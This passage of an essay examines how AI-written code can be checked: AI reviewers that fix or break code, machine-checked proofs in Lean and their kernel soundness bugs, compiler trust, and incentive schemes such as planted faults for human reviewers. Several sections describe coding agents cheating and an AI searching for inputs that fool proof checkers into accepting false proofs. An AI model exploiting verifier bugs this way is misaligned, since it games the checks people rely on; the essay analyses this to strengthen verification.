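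Human errors may also vary more from one person to the next. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research on code tests in which errors in AI-written checks clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread. If that holds for review, a second person would add more than a second copy of a model. In *PROBE* (2026), five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together found only 26.7% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, which is another reason to keep people involved.

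Dong's work on scientific data gives the clearest case of two checks with different weaknesses. Dong planted faults such as mixed units and duplicated rows in 140 small tables. A program that applied rules from each table's documentation flagged 92, and the AI reviewer flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, compared with about 114 expected if the two checks caught faults independently. The AI caught some mixed units and swapped columns that the rules missed, but it flagged none of the tables with duplicated rows.

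In a related experiment on research reports, a fixed check caught all 49 reports in which the files disagreed. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere, because it only compared the files. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right result from the code. Dong chose which faults to plant, and with a different mixture the fixed check and the AI reviewer could catch more of the same faults. Still, these results are a reason to spend the next $20 on a test or a fixed rule after two or three AI reviews.

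### Reviewers that break working code

An AI reviewer that edits code can also introduce faults. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review each other's work and their own. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a complete final program, which hidden tests checked.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before and after |
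|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts cost about $1.40 for each additional problem solved. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts made them worse, even though the two models came from different vendors. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed.

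Suppose a share *d* of drafts is faulty, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the faulty ones and breaks a share *b* of the working ones. The share of faulty code after review is

*d* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *d*) × *b*.

Review helps only if the share of drafts that are faulty, *d*, is greater than *b* / (*b* + *f*), where *b* is the share of working drafts the reviewer breaks and *f* is the share of faulty drafts it fixes. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of Claude's faulty drafts and broke 12% of its working ones, so its review would have helped only if more than about 29% of the drafts had been faulty, but fewer than 9% were.

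This puts a second limit on the chain. If *f* and *b* stay the same in every round, repeated editing brings the share of faulty code toward *b* / (*b* + *f*) and no lower, even if the reviews are free. For Claude editing GPT-5.5's drafts, this limit is about 7%. The real limit could well be higher, since the faults left after each round are probably harder to fix.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, since the reviewers couldn't run tests or simply leave a comment. Only ten of Claude's drafts were faulty, so the rate at which reviewers fixed them is very uncertain. A team can limit the damage by telling the reviewer to keep working code unless it can point to a specific fault, and by rerunning the tests after every edit. The same precautions make sense when a reviewer only comments, because a coding agent that acts on a mistaken comment can also break working code.

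## Can a machine-checked proof end the chain of checking?

The checks described so far, whether people or AI systems do them, consist of reading code or running it on examples. They can miss a fault in code that nobody read carefully or in a case that nobody ran. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a machine checking the proof. One proof covers every possible input. The online shop could never test every order a customer might place, but it could in principle prove that no order gets the same discount code twice.

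### Why the author can be untrustworthy

People write machine-checked proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Each has a kernel, a fairly small proof checker that tests every step against fixed rules of logic. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving it. An AI might try thousands of dead ends before it finds a proof, but the kernel only has to check the final version.

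The same AI can therefore write both the program and the proof. An agent's own proof can be strong evidence, unlike its own tests, as long as someone else chose what it had to prove.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon's cloud division, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* for a proof-checking kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. Everything outside the kernel, including the AI, can then be wrong or even dishonest without letting a bad proof through. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read a 4,000-line kernel in ten hours, and wouldn't have to read it again for the next program. De Moura adds that the company selling the AI shouldn't also supply the checker, because of the conflict of interest.

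Until recently, proving code correct took far too much work for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to reduce this work enough for proofs to replace human review. Programmers would then no longer look at AI-written code, just as they don't look at the machine code their compiler produces.

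### A compression library with a proof

An early test of this idea on everyday software is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, had Claude write it with very little human guidance. Claude produced a readable version in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. In ordinary notation, the main theorem is

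decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*

for all data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level, which is the setting for how hard the program tries to shrink a file. In other words, you always get back exactly what you put in. Tests could confirm this for a million files, but the number of possible files under a gigabyte is far beyond what any computer could try.

De Moura explains that Claude set the size limit at a value that was enough to complete the proof. The limit has nothing to do with compression. A June presentation by Lean (2026) has a newer form of the theorem, in which the program's user sets the limit.

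The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the output is smaller, that other programs can open it, or that lean-zip copes with a damaged file. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The zlib tests and the other theorems cover some of these gaps, but someone who knows only that the library is "verified" can't tell how many.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip in April 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it knew the code was supposed to have no bugs. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

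They found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find a crash in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. That code accepted the size in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file whose header gave an enormous size could make the program run out of memory.

The agent also found a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. If a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the runtime could allocate a tiny one, and the program would then write past the end of that block. This fault was more serious because it affected every version of Lean up to then, and every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

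The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it isn't due to the proofs alone. Lean's ordinary safeguards rule out many memory faults even in unverified programs. The fuzzing also tested mainly for crashes and memory faults, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back. Still, the location of the two bugs fits an earlier result. In 2011, tests with a tool called Csmith found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a partly verified compiler, but none in its verified optimization steps.

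### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind, called a soundness bug, lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who can make a kernel accept one contradiction can make it accept any statement.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you always reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the incorrect proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

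In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel converts certain complicated definitions into simpler ones before it checks them. In a rare case, the conversion dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked it. Nanoda did check that part, but a bug made it accept the particular nonsense the disproof contained there. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

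On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the problem. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO reviewed it and suggested improvements before the team merged it, so the repair to the proof checker went through ordinary code review.

This was one of several such bugs found in 2026. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding another soundness bug a few days earlier, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to derive a contradiction, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. AI also helped people find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

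None of this is a reason to doubt the theorems that people and AI systems have proved in Lean. The Collatz bug and Selsam's three all required a deliberately constructed input, so nobody would run into them while honestly proving a theorem. Anyone can also run a repaired checker over old proofs. The fastest new checker gets through all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds. By contrast, a team that finds out one of its human reviewers was careless can't simply repeat two years of reviews.

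Soundness bugs matter when an author might cheat, as coding agents sometimes do. An agent that gets credit whenever the kernel accepts its proof has a reason to look for bugs in the kernel.

### Do independent checkers solve the problem?

De Moura's main defense is to have many kernels, written by different people in different languages. If a false proof gets past one, another should reject it. After the Collatz disproof got past two kernels, de Moura maintained that "checking with an independent kernel still works", because defeating the method had taken two distinct bugs. Users just need current versions of both checkers.

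Lawrence Paulson, who worked on Isabelle for many years, was less impressed by independent checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires a system like Lean to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either.

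The bugs found over the following weeks partly support both. Selsam's first search turned up several mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The results for the August bugs were mixed, according to the September release notes from Lean (2026).

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean, another checker |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check behind the Collatz disproof | Fault absent, but an old version accepted the disproof through its own bug | Same fault |
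| Answers that depended on the order of earlier questions | Caught both known false proofs | No result given |
| Wrong answer about whether something counts as a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Fault probably absent |
| Memory fault caused by an overflowing counter | Fault absent | No result given, but it runs on the same runtime |

The proposition bug is the clearest evidence against relying on two checkers, since one false proof got past both without exploiting an unrelated weakness in nanoda. The Collatz bug raises a similar concern about lean4lean, which lacked the same check as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had ported the relevant part from there. Shared misses like these limit proof checkers just as they limit AI reviewers.

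The number of checkers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they give. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as a modified copy of nanoda, so agreement between the two adds little. Agreement with kiota is worth more because its developers wrote it from scratch. Kiota gave no wrong answers on the tests in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, but declined to answer a few.

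The Collatz case also reveals a problem with multiplying the checkers' failure rates, even if they fail independently on honest proofs. An AI trying to get a false proof accepted can search for an input that defeats both checkers, and a gap in one may help it exploit a gap in the other. Because the official kernel ignored part of the disproof, that part could contain whatever nanoda would wrongly accept. Lean (2026) makes the same point in its notice of the fix. Another checker still makes the search harder, but nobody can calculate how much harder from the checkers' record on honest proofs.

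Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and the Collatz bug was in the code for one of them. Isabelle and the related system HOL Light start from a few simple principles and derive everything else outside the kernel. A mistake in the derived parts can make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. Building a system this way takes a great deal of extra work, which Paulson likens to breaking rocks. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, its relative HOL4, or "the ultimate", a verified version of HOL Light called Candle.

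Lean's developers have also begun to verify their checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

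The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the check is somewhat circular. A soundness bug in that kernel could in principle have let a false proof through. That seems unlikely, because the known bugs require deliberate exploitation, and other kernels can check the same proof. The arena includes con-leche among its test cases, and kiota accepted it.

A single command now reruns a proof through the official kernel and four others, but it doesn't yet work well for the largest projects, some of which have tens of millions of lines.

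### Proving the right thing

Even a perfect kernel would establish only that a program matches a statement. Somebody still has to judge whether it's the right statement.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version that looks right but refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, because nobody could prove the statement and somebody would soon ask why.

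A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the shop's specification is only that no order gets the same discount code twice, a program that rejects every code meets it. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but no customer could use a discount code. To rule this out, the specification must also require the shop to accept valid codes. Someone then has to define "valid", including whether "spring10" and "SPRING10" are the same code and whether codes apply to gift cards.

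Proof can still greatly reduce how much people have to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. A correct statement of the theorem takes only a few lines, so a person can read those and let the kernel check the proof.

Other statements take longer to check because they rely on many definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Xena reports that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Reading them at the same pace would take 14 hours, though definitions of exotic mathematical objects surely take longer to read than ordinary code. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.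 This makes sense, because an error in one of the definitions would probably have made the list wrong and therefore impossible to prove.

A reader also needs to know which statement a proof is about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of those, the code covers something other than the paper's main theorem, such as an intermediate result. These formal proofs are valid, and OpenAI never claimed that they covered the main theorems. But someone who knew only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that the kernel had checked its main theorem.

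Kleppmann thinks AI could also help with the specification by translating between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can do this faithfully in every case, because resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem. An AI may well translate most ordinary specifications correctly, but the kernel can't check the translation because the original request isn't written in logic.

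Software is also hard to specify because often nobody has settled what the program should do. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, note that Python has no precise written definition. In practice, the program CPython defines the language, because it runs almost all Python code. Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and prove theorems about the copies. A second agent then reviewed each function, and 4,071 have passed so far.

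The theorems are about the copies, so confidence in the real program still depends on the tests and on an AI reviewer. But trying to state exactly what each function does in unusual cases also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

A specification can also be wrong for code that experts have verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of a cryptographic library called libcrux, two of them in the specification itself. The company was in an angry public dispute with the library's makers, who had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code, so this is one side's account. If it's correct, the proofs may have been valid but checked the code against a wrong specification.

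De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the discount codes, that program might compare every pair of codes on an order, one at a time. An AI could then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same answer. People would have to read only the slow program, which might be a dozen lines long.

This makes the specification easier to read, but somebody still has to choose it. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and says that a public specification makes such choices visible but doesn't settle them. A proof also doesn't determine who should compensate the people a bad specification harms.

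### The compiler underneath

Kleppmann's comparison with compilers is apt, but compilers have their own regress. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described it in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined an attacker who works roughly as follows.

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see this.
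2. So the attacker adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered compiler once and then restores the original source code.

The secret password no longer appears in any source code, but every new compiler built with the altered one inherits the trick. Neither reading the source code nor proving something about it will reveal it. A tool for inspecting machine code might help, but the compiler that built the tool could also have been altered.

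David A. Wheeler devised a practical test called diverse double-compiling and developed it fully in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose you suspect your compiler, A, which people normally build by using A to compile its own source code. You also have an unrelated compiler, B.

1. Use B to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler should behave as A's source says it should, although its machine code will look different because B produced it.
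2. Use that new compiler to compile A's source code again.
3. Compare the result with the copy of A you have been using. If A is clean, the two should be identical, down to the last bit.

The last step works because two compilers that behave identically produce identical output, even if their own binaries differ. If A contains Thompson's trick, its copy of itself will contain the trick too, while the copy that started from B won't. The test requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. B can be old, slow and have unrelated quirks, as long as it compiles A correctly and doesn't contain a matching trick.

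Lean's developers use a similar idea against compiler faults. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make con-leche work incorrectly even though its algorithm is proved correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to trigger matching faults in two different compilers or runtimes, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

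But B also came from an earlier compiler, which came from one before it, and so on. People who work on "bootstrappable builds" start from a seed, a program so small that a person can check every byte, and build everything else from readable source code. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which maintains a large collection of free software, announced that it could build its packages from a seed of 357 bytes. That seed does little more than turn typed digits into machine code. It builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, until there is a simple C compiler, then an old version of the standard C compiler, and finally a modern version.

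Besides the 357 bytes, the build still relied on an existing Linux system and a ready-made program to manage the steps. A small seed protects only against tricks hidden in old machine code. Somebody could still hide a fault in the millions of lines of readable source code used in the later stages.

### How small can the trusted base get?

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a check to be reliable. For a machine-checked proof about a program, it includes the specification, the rules of logic, the kernel, whatever the kernel runs on, and the compiler that turns the verified code into an executable. The kernel's line count therefore measures only part of the trusted base. Lean's kernel, for example, relied on an outside library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of that library had bugs that could make the kernel accept a false statement.

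The trusted base also depends on how people use the tool. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean lets users settle some questions by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through every step. In one extreme case, the compiled version of a text function gave a different answer from its mathematical definition, and Trail of Bits used the mismatch to derive a contradiction.

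The kernel had no bug here. Anyone who used Lean to list the assumptions behind the "theorem" would have seen an extra one, which meant that the proof also relied on the compiler being correct. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the mismatch itself within five days.

The software that people have to trust can be made very small, but the other things they have to trust are harder to reduce. HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines, which a specialist could read in an afternoon. For a larger kernel, con-leche shows that AI can help with the verification.

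The logic is one part of the trusted base. Gödel proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the proof about con-leche has to assume that a set theory is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, start from the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, plus infinitely many "inaccessible" infinite sizes, is consistent. These sizes are so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. More code can't remove the consistency assumption, but mathematicians have studied such theories for decades without finding a contradiction, so it's probably the least worrying part of the trusted base.

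Hardware is a more practical concern. Coopersmith (2026), in a reply on a mailing list about open-source security, points out that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in common processors that let programs learn data they weren't supposed to see. The proofs assumed a model of the processor that real processors didn't match. Running a proof checker on several kinds of processor helps against a fault in one of them, but a program can still leak data if its customers' processors have these flaws.

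For most business software, though, the specification is likely to be the weakest part. Even if the shop checked a proof about its discount codes with five kernels, someone from the sales team would still need to read the specification and notice that it doesn't mention gift cards.

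## What keeps the last reviewer careful?

Nobody checks the last person in a chain of reviewers. At the online shop, that might be the member of the sales team who reads the specification for discount codes. If that person approves it, the shop can't tell whether they read it carefully or not at all, because both leave the same record. Economists have studied this problem in restaurants, police forces and airports, and have proposed several ways to get the last person to check carefully. These proposals deal more with effort than with skill, and a reviewer who tries hard can still miss a fault.

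### Make the owner the reviewer

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that the person who monitors everyone else needs no supervisor if that person keeps the firm's profit and bears its losses. Suppose ten programmers share a firm's profits equally, and an hour of careful review costs the reviewer $50 in effort but saves the firm $200. The reviewer's share of the saving is $20, so the reviewer is $30 better off skipping the review. If one person instead pays the other nine a wage and keeps whatever is left, that person gains the full $200 from an hour of careful review.

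The same reasoning is a problem for long chains of human reviewers. The cost rule for adding reviewers treats each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but a reviewer who knows that three colleagues will also read a change has less reason to read it closely.

Alchian and Demsetz's answer fits a small business whose owner can read code and would pay for any mistake. It fits a large company badly, because the employees who review the code bear little of the loss, which falls on shareholders instead. Customers may also bear much of the loss, in which case even an owner who reviews the code has too little reason to be careful.

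An owner who reviews can also have a reason to be unfair. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) points out that paying workers for good work costs the owner money, so the owner may prefer not to find any good work. For example, an owner who pays freelancers for each accepted change saves money by rejecting good changes, at least if the owner won't need those freelancers again.

The monitor doesn't have to be the owner, either. In an anecdote that economists repeat, an American passenger on the Yangtze was horrified to see an overseer whipping the men who hauled the boat upstream. The captain explained that the men owned the right to haul boats there and had hired the overseer themselves.

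Bengt Holmström proposed paying everyone when the result is good and nobody when it's bad. A software team could get a bonus for every quarter without a production incident. But Rahman notes that this only works if everyone can observe the result. Many faults take years to cause trouble, and until then a team that reads none of the code would also collect the bonus.

### Guardians who watch each other

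Leonid Hurwicz (2007) addressed the regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, observing that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". One guard can watch several others, but only as many as time allows.

Hurwicz defines successful enforcement as making a rule less attractive to break than to follow. He thought it too strict to require this regardless of what others do, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying when everyone else cheats. On a team that approves all code without reading it, a lone careful reviewer delays colleagues' work and gets little thanks for it.

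Hurwicz described several ways the chain can end:

- **Mechanical enforcement.** Some parking lots have spikes that slash the tires of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. A code-hosting site that refuses to merge a change with failing tests works similarly, although somebody still has to write good tests.
- **Intervenors.** This was Hurwicz's word for people whose own ethics rule out bad behavior and who have the power to discourage it in others. A respected senior engineer might be one. A company can try to promote such people, but it can't count on having enough of them.
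- **Voters.** Citizens can vote out officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates, so they can act as the top level of guardians. Customers have some of this power when they can switch to another shop, but they can only react to faults they notice.
- **A circle.** Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3.

As Hurwicz said, the circle works only if watching a guard makes that guard honest, which is a big assumption. Three engineers who review each other's code might keep each other careful, but they might also learn that approving their colleagues' changes quickly gets their own approved quickly. Three AI reviewers would have less reason to trade favors, but they could still miss the same problems.

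Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors. Higher officials set up a sting operation and prosecuted the corrupt members. The officials didn't have to be especially virtuous to do this, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

### Paying a reviewer to find planted faults

Rahman built the sting into a contract. In the opening example, Ann owns a restaurant, and Bob is supposed to count the till every night and report whether the money matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can collect it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

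In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. In the *American Economic Review* version (2012), Rahman describes this as making the monitor "responsible for monitoring".

The same contract could work for code. Suppose a manager secretly plants a fault in 10% of changes, and reading a change costs the reviewer $50 in effort. Under Rahman's formula, the manager pays the reviewer $50 / 0.9, or about $56, for correctly passing a clean change, and $50 / 0.1, or $500, for correctly reporting a planted fault.

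| What the reviewer does | Average pay | Effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the change and reports honestly | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Approves without reading | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Reports a fault without reading | $50 | $0 | $50 |

All three choices are equally good for the reviewer, so slightly higher payments make reading the best one. The manager can also pay only for reports that describe the planted fault, since a reviewer who hasn't read the code is unlikely to guess it.

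Rahman's result holds only if the manager commits to the payments in advance and the reviewer doesn't find out which changes contain planted faults. If the author knows which changes these are and tells the reviewer, neither has to make an effort. Rahman calls this vulnerability to collusion a notable weakness. The payments also grow as planted faults get rarer. If only 1% of changes contain one, the reward for finding it is $5,000.

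Honest mistakes cause another difficulty. If the till is short on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's model, because the other workers follow their instructions once the incentives are right. Programmers make honest mistakes all the time, so a manager would also have to reward reports of real faults, and somebody would have to judge whether those reports were correct.

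Rahman also explains why the chain doesn't need another monitor above the manager. With two or more workers, the contract can pay the reviewer's penalties to the workers, so all the payments add up to zero. The manager then gains no money by lying about where the planted faults were.

Some shortcuts can't be detected, but Rahman shows that they needn't matter. A shortcut that leads to exactly the same reports as careful monitoring, whatever the workers do, catches the same lapses. For example, an engineer might secretly let an AI read the code. If the AI's reports would always match the engineer's own, the company still finds the same faults, though the engineer learns less about the code.

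Organizations already use versions of this contract. Rahman's examples include US airport security, which adds images of bombs to inspectors' X-ray screens, and police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, sometimes mixes images of known quality with the ones workers are asked to judge.

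### How often to audit

A company can also pay reviewers normally, check a random sample of their work, and penalize those who skipped a review. Suppose skipping a review saves effort worth *e*, the company audits a share *p* of reviews, and anyone caught pays a penalty *F*. Skipping is a bad bet when

*p* × *F* > *e*.

If skipping a review saves $50 and the penalty is $2,000, the break-even audit rate is 2.5%, so auditing just over 25 of every 1,000 reviews is enough to deter skipping. The table shows how this changes with the penalty, if each audit costs $50.

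| Penalty | Share of reviews to audit | Cost of audits per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | $12,500 |
| $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | $1,250 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | $250 |

In principle, a company can check reviewers less often if the penalty for slacking is larger, a trade-off that Rahman credits to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. But few employers could take $10,000 from an engineer over one skipped review. A realistic penalty is a smaller bonus or losing the right to approve changes. When payments are capped, Rahman's general condition for keeping reviewers careful is that the gain from slacking can't exceed the cap multiplied by a measure of how much slacking changes what the company observes.

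The simple formula also assumes that audits always catch careless reviewers and never punish careful ones. Suppose instead that the company fines reviewers $2,000 for every planted fault they miss, and that careful reviewers miss 30% of them while skimmers miss 90%. Reviewing carefully then lowers the chance of a fine for each planted fault by only 60 percentage points, so the company has to plant faults in more than 4.2% of changes to discourage skimming. At that rate, careful reviewers lose about $25 per review on average in fines, and will probably want higher pay to make up for it.

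An auditor who checks the last reviewer can be lazy too. Financial auditors have oversight bodies that inspect their work, but those inspectors could also be careless. Planting faults in the code helps because their locations are recorded before the review starts, so checking whether the reviewer found them takes much less judgment than repeating the review.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

Planted faults can measure reviewers even when no money is at stake. The programmer Gerald Weinberg suggested the idea in 1970, borrowing it from an air defense system that showed artificial targets to radar operators to keep them alert. *Software Quality* describes how Harlan Mills of IBM used it in 1972 to estimate the number of faults in a program. One member of a team secretly adds some faults, and the others look for as many faults as they can. The estimate is

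real faults in total = real faults found × (planted faults / planted faults found).

If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults, along with 30 real ones, they have presumably found 75% of the real faults too. There should be about 40 real faults in total, so about 10 remain.

With only 20 planted faults, though, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of them is consistent with a true catch rate of about 51% to 91%, which would leave between 3 and 29 real faults undetected.

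*Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997) recommends planting faults that cover all of the program's functions and range from cosmetic errors to crashes. It also recommends limiting each fault to one or two added lines, because teams sometimes forget to remove planted faults or introduce new ones while removing them. A team can avoid most of this danger by planting faults in separate pull requests and blocking those from merging.

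The article also describes a method that needs no planted faults. Two groups test the whole product separately. If one finds 400 faults, the other finds 350, and 150 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 350 / 150, or about 933. The groups have found 600 different faults, so about 333 remain.

This works only if the groups miss faults independently. Suppose two copies of an AI reviewer check a program with 100 faults. Neither copy can detect 30 of them, and each independently finds 70% of the rest. Each copy then finds 49 faults, about 34 of which the other also finds, so the formula estimates a total of 70 and omits the 30 that neither copy can detect.

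The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, for Dong's faulty data tables, where the fixed rules and the AI had very different weaknesses. The true number was 140.

### When planted faults are too easy

Mills's estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) summarizes earlier research which found that people tend to plant simpler faults than those that occur naturally. The paper suggests this may be why the method has worked for errors that are easy to find but failed for difficult ones.

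*RTLReviewBench* tested twelve AI reviewers on two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a real bug written by an AI and the other with a small planted error, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Using the planted errors to estimate the number of missed real bugs would therefore give about 9, less than a third of the true number. One possible reason is that a planted error changes a single visible symbol, while the AI's own bugs are part of code that looks right throughout.

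In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) report a far larger gap. They scored AI reviewers from 0 to 1 on a combination of how many bugs they found and how many of their comments were correct. The best reviewer scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. But the typical planted example was 5 lines long and the typical real one was 117, and the researchers extracted the locations of the real bugs automatically, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with whether the bugs were planted. One of the researchers also works for a company associated with a code review product.

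There is also evidence in favor of planted faults, mostly from mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and counts how many of these "mutants" the tests catch. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study at Google, found strong evidence that tests which catch mutants also catch real faults. Developers who saw mutants also wrote more and better tests. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number of undetected mutants closely tracks the number of real faults left in a program. However, *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites research showing that traditional mutants don't expose certain kinds of real faults.

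These results can all be true. Whether an error looks suspicious strongly affects whether a reader finds it, but not whether a test does, because tests find faults by running the code. A measure can also rank two programs or two reviewers correctly while underestimating how many faults remain. Planted faults are therefore better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many faults are left.

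A team can make the faults more realistic. For *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a test of how well AI models fix bugs, researchers first tried simple mutations, but leading models scored at least 90%. The researchers then had an AI write mistakes that a programmer might plausibly make on the same task. A team can also use bugs from its own history, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

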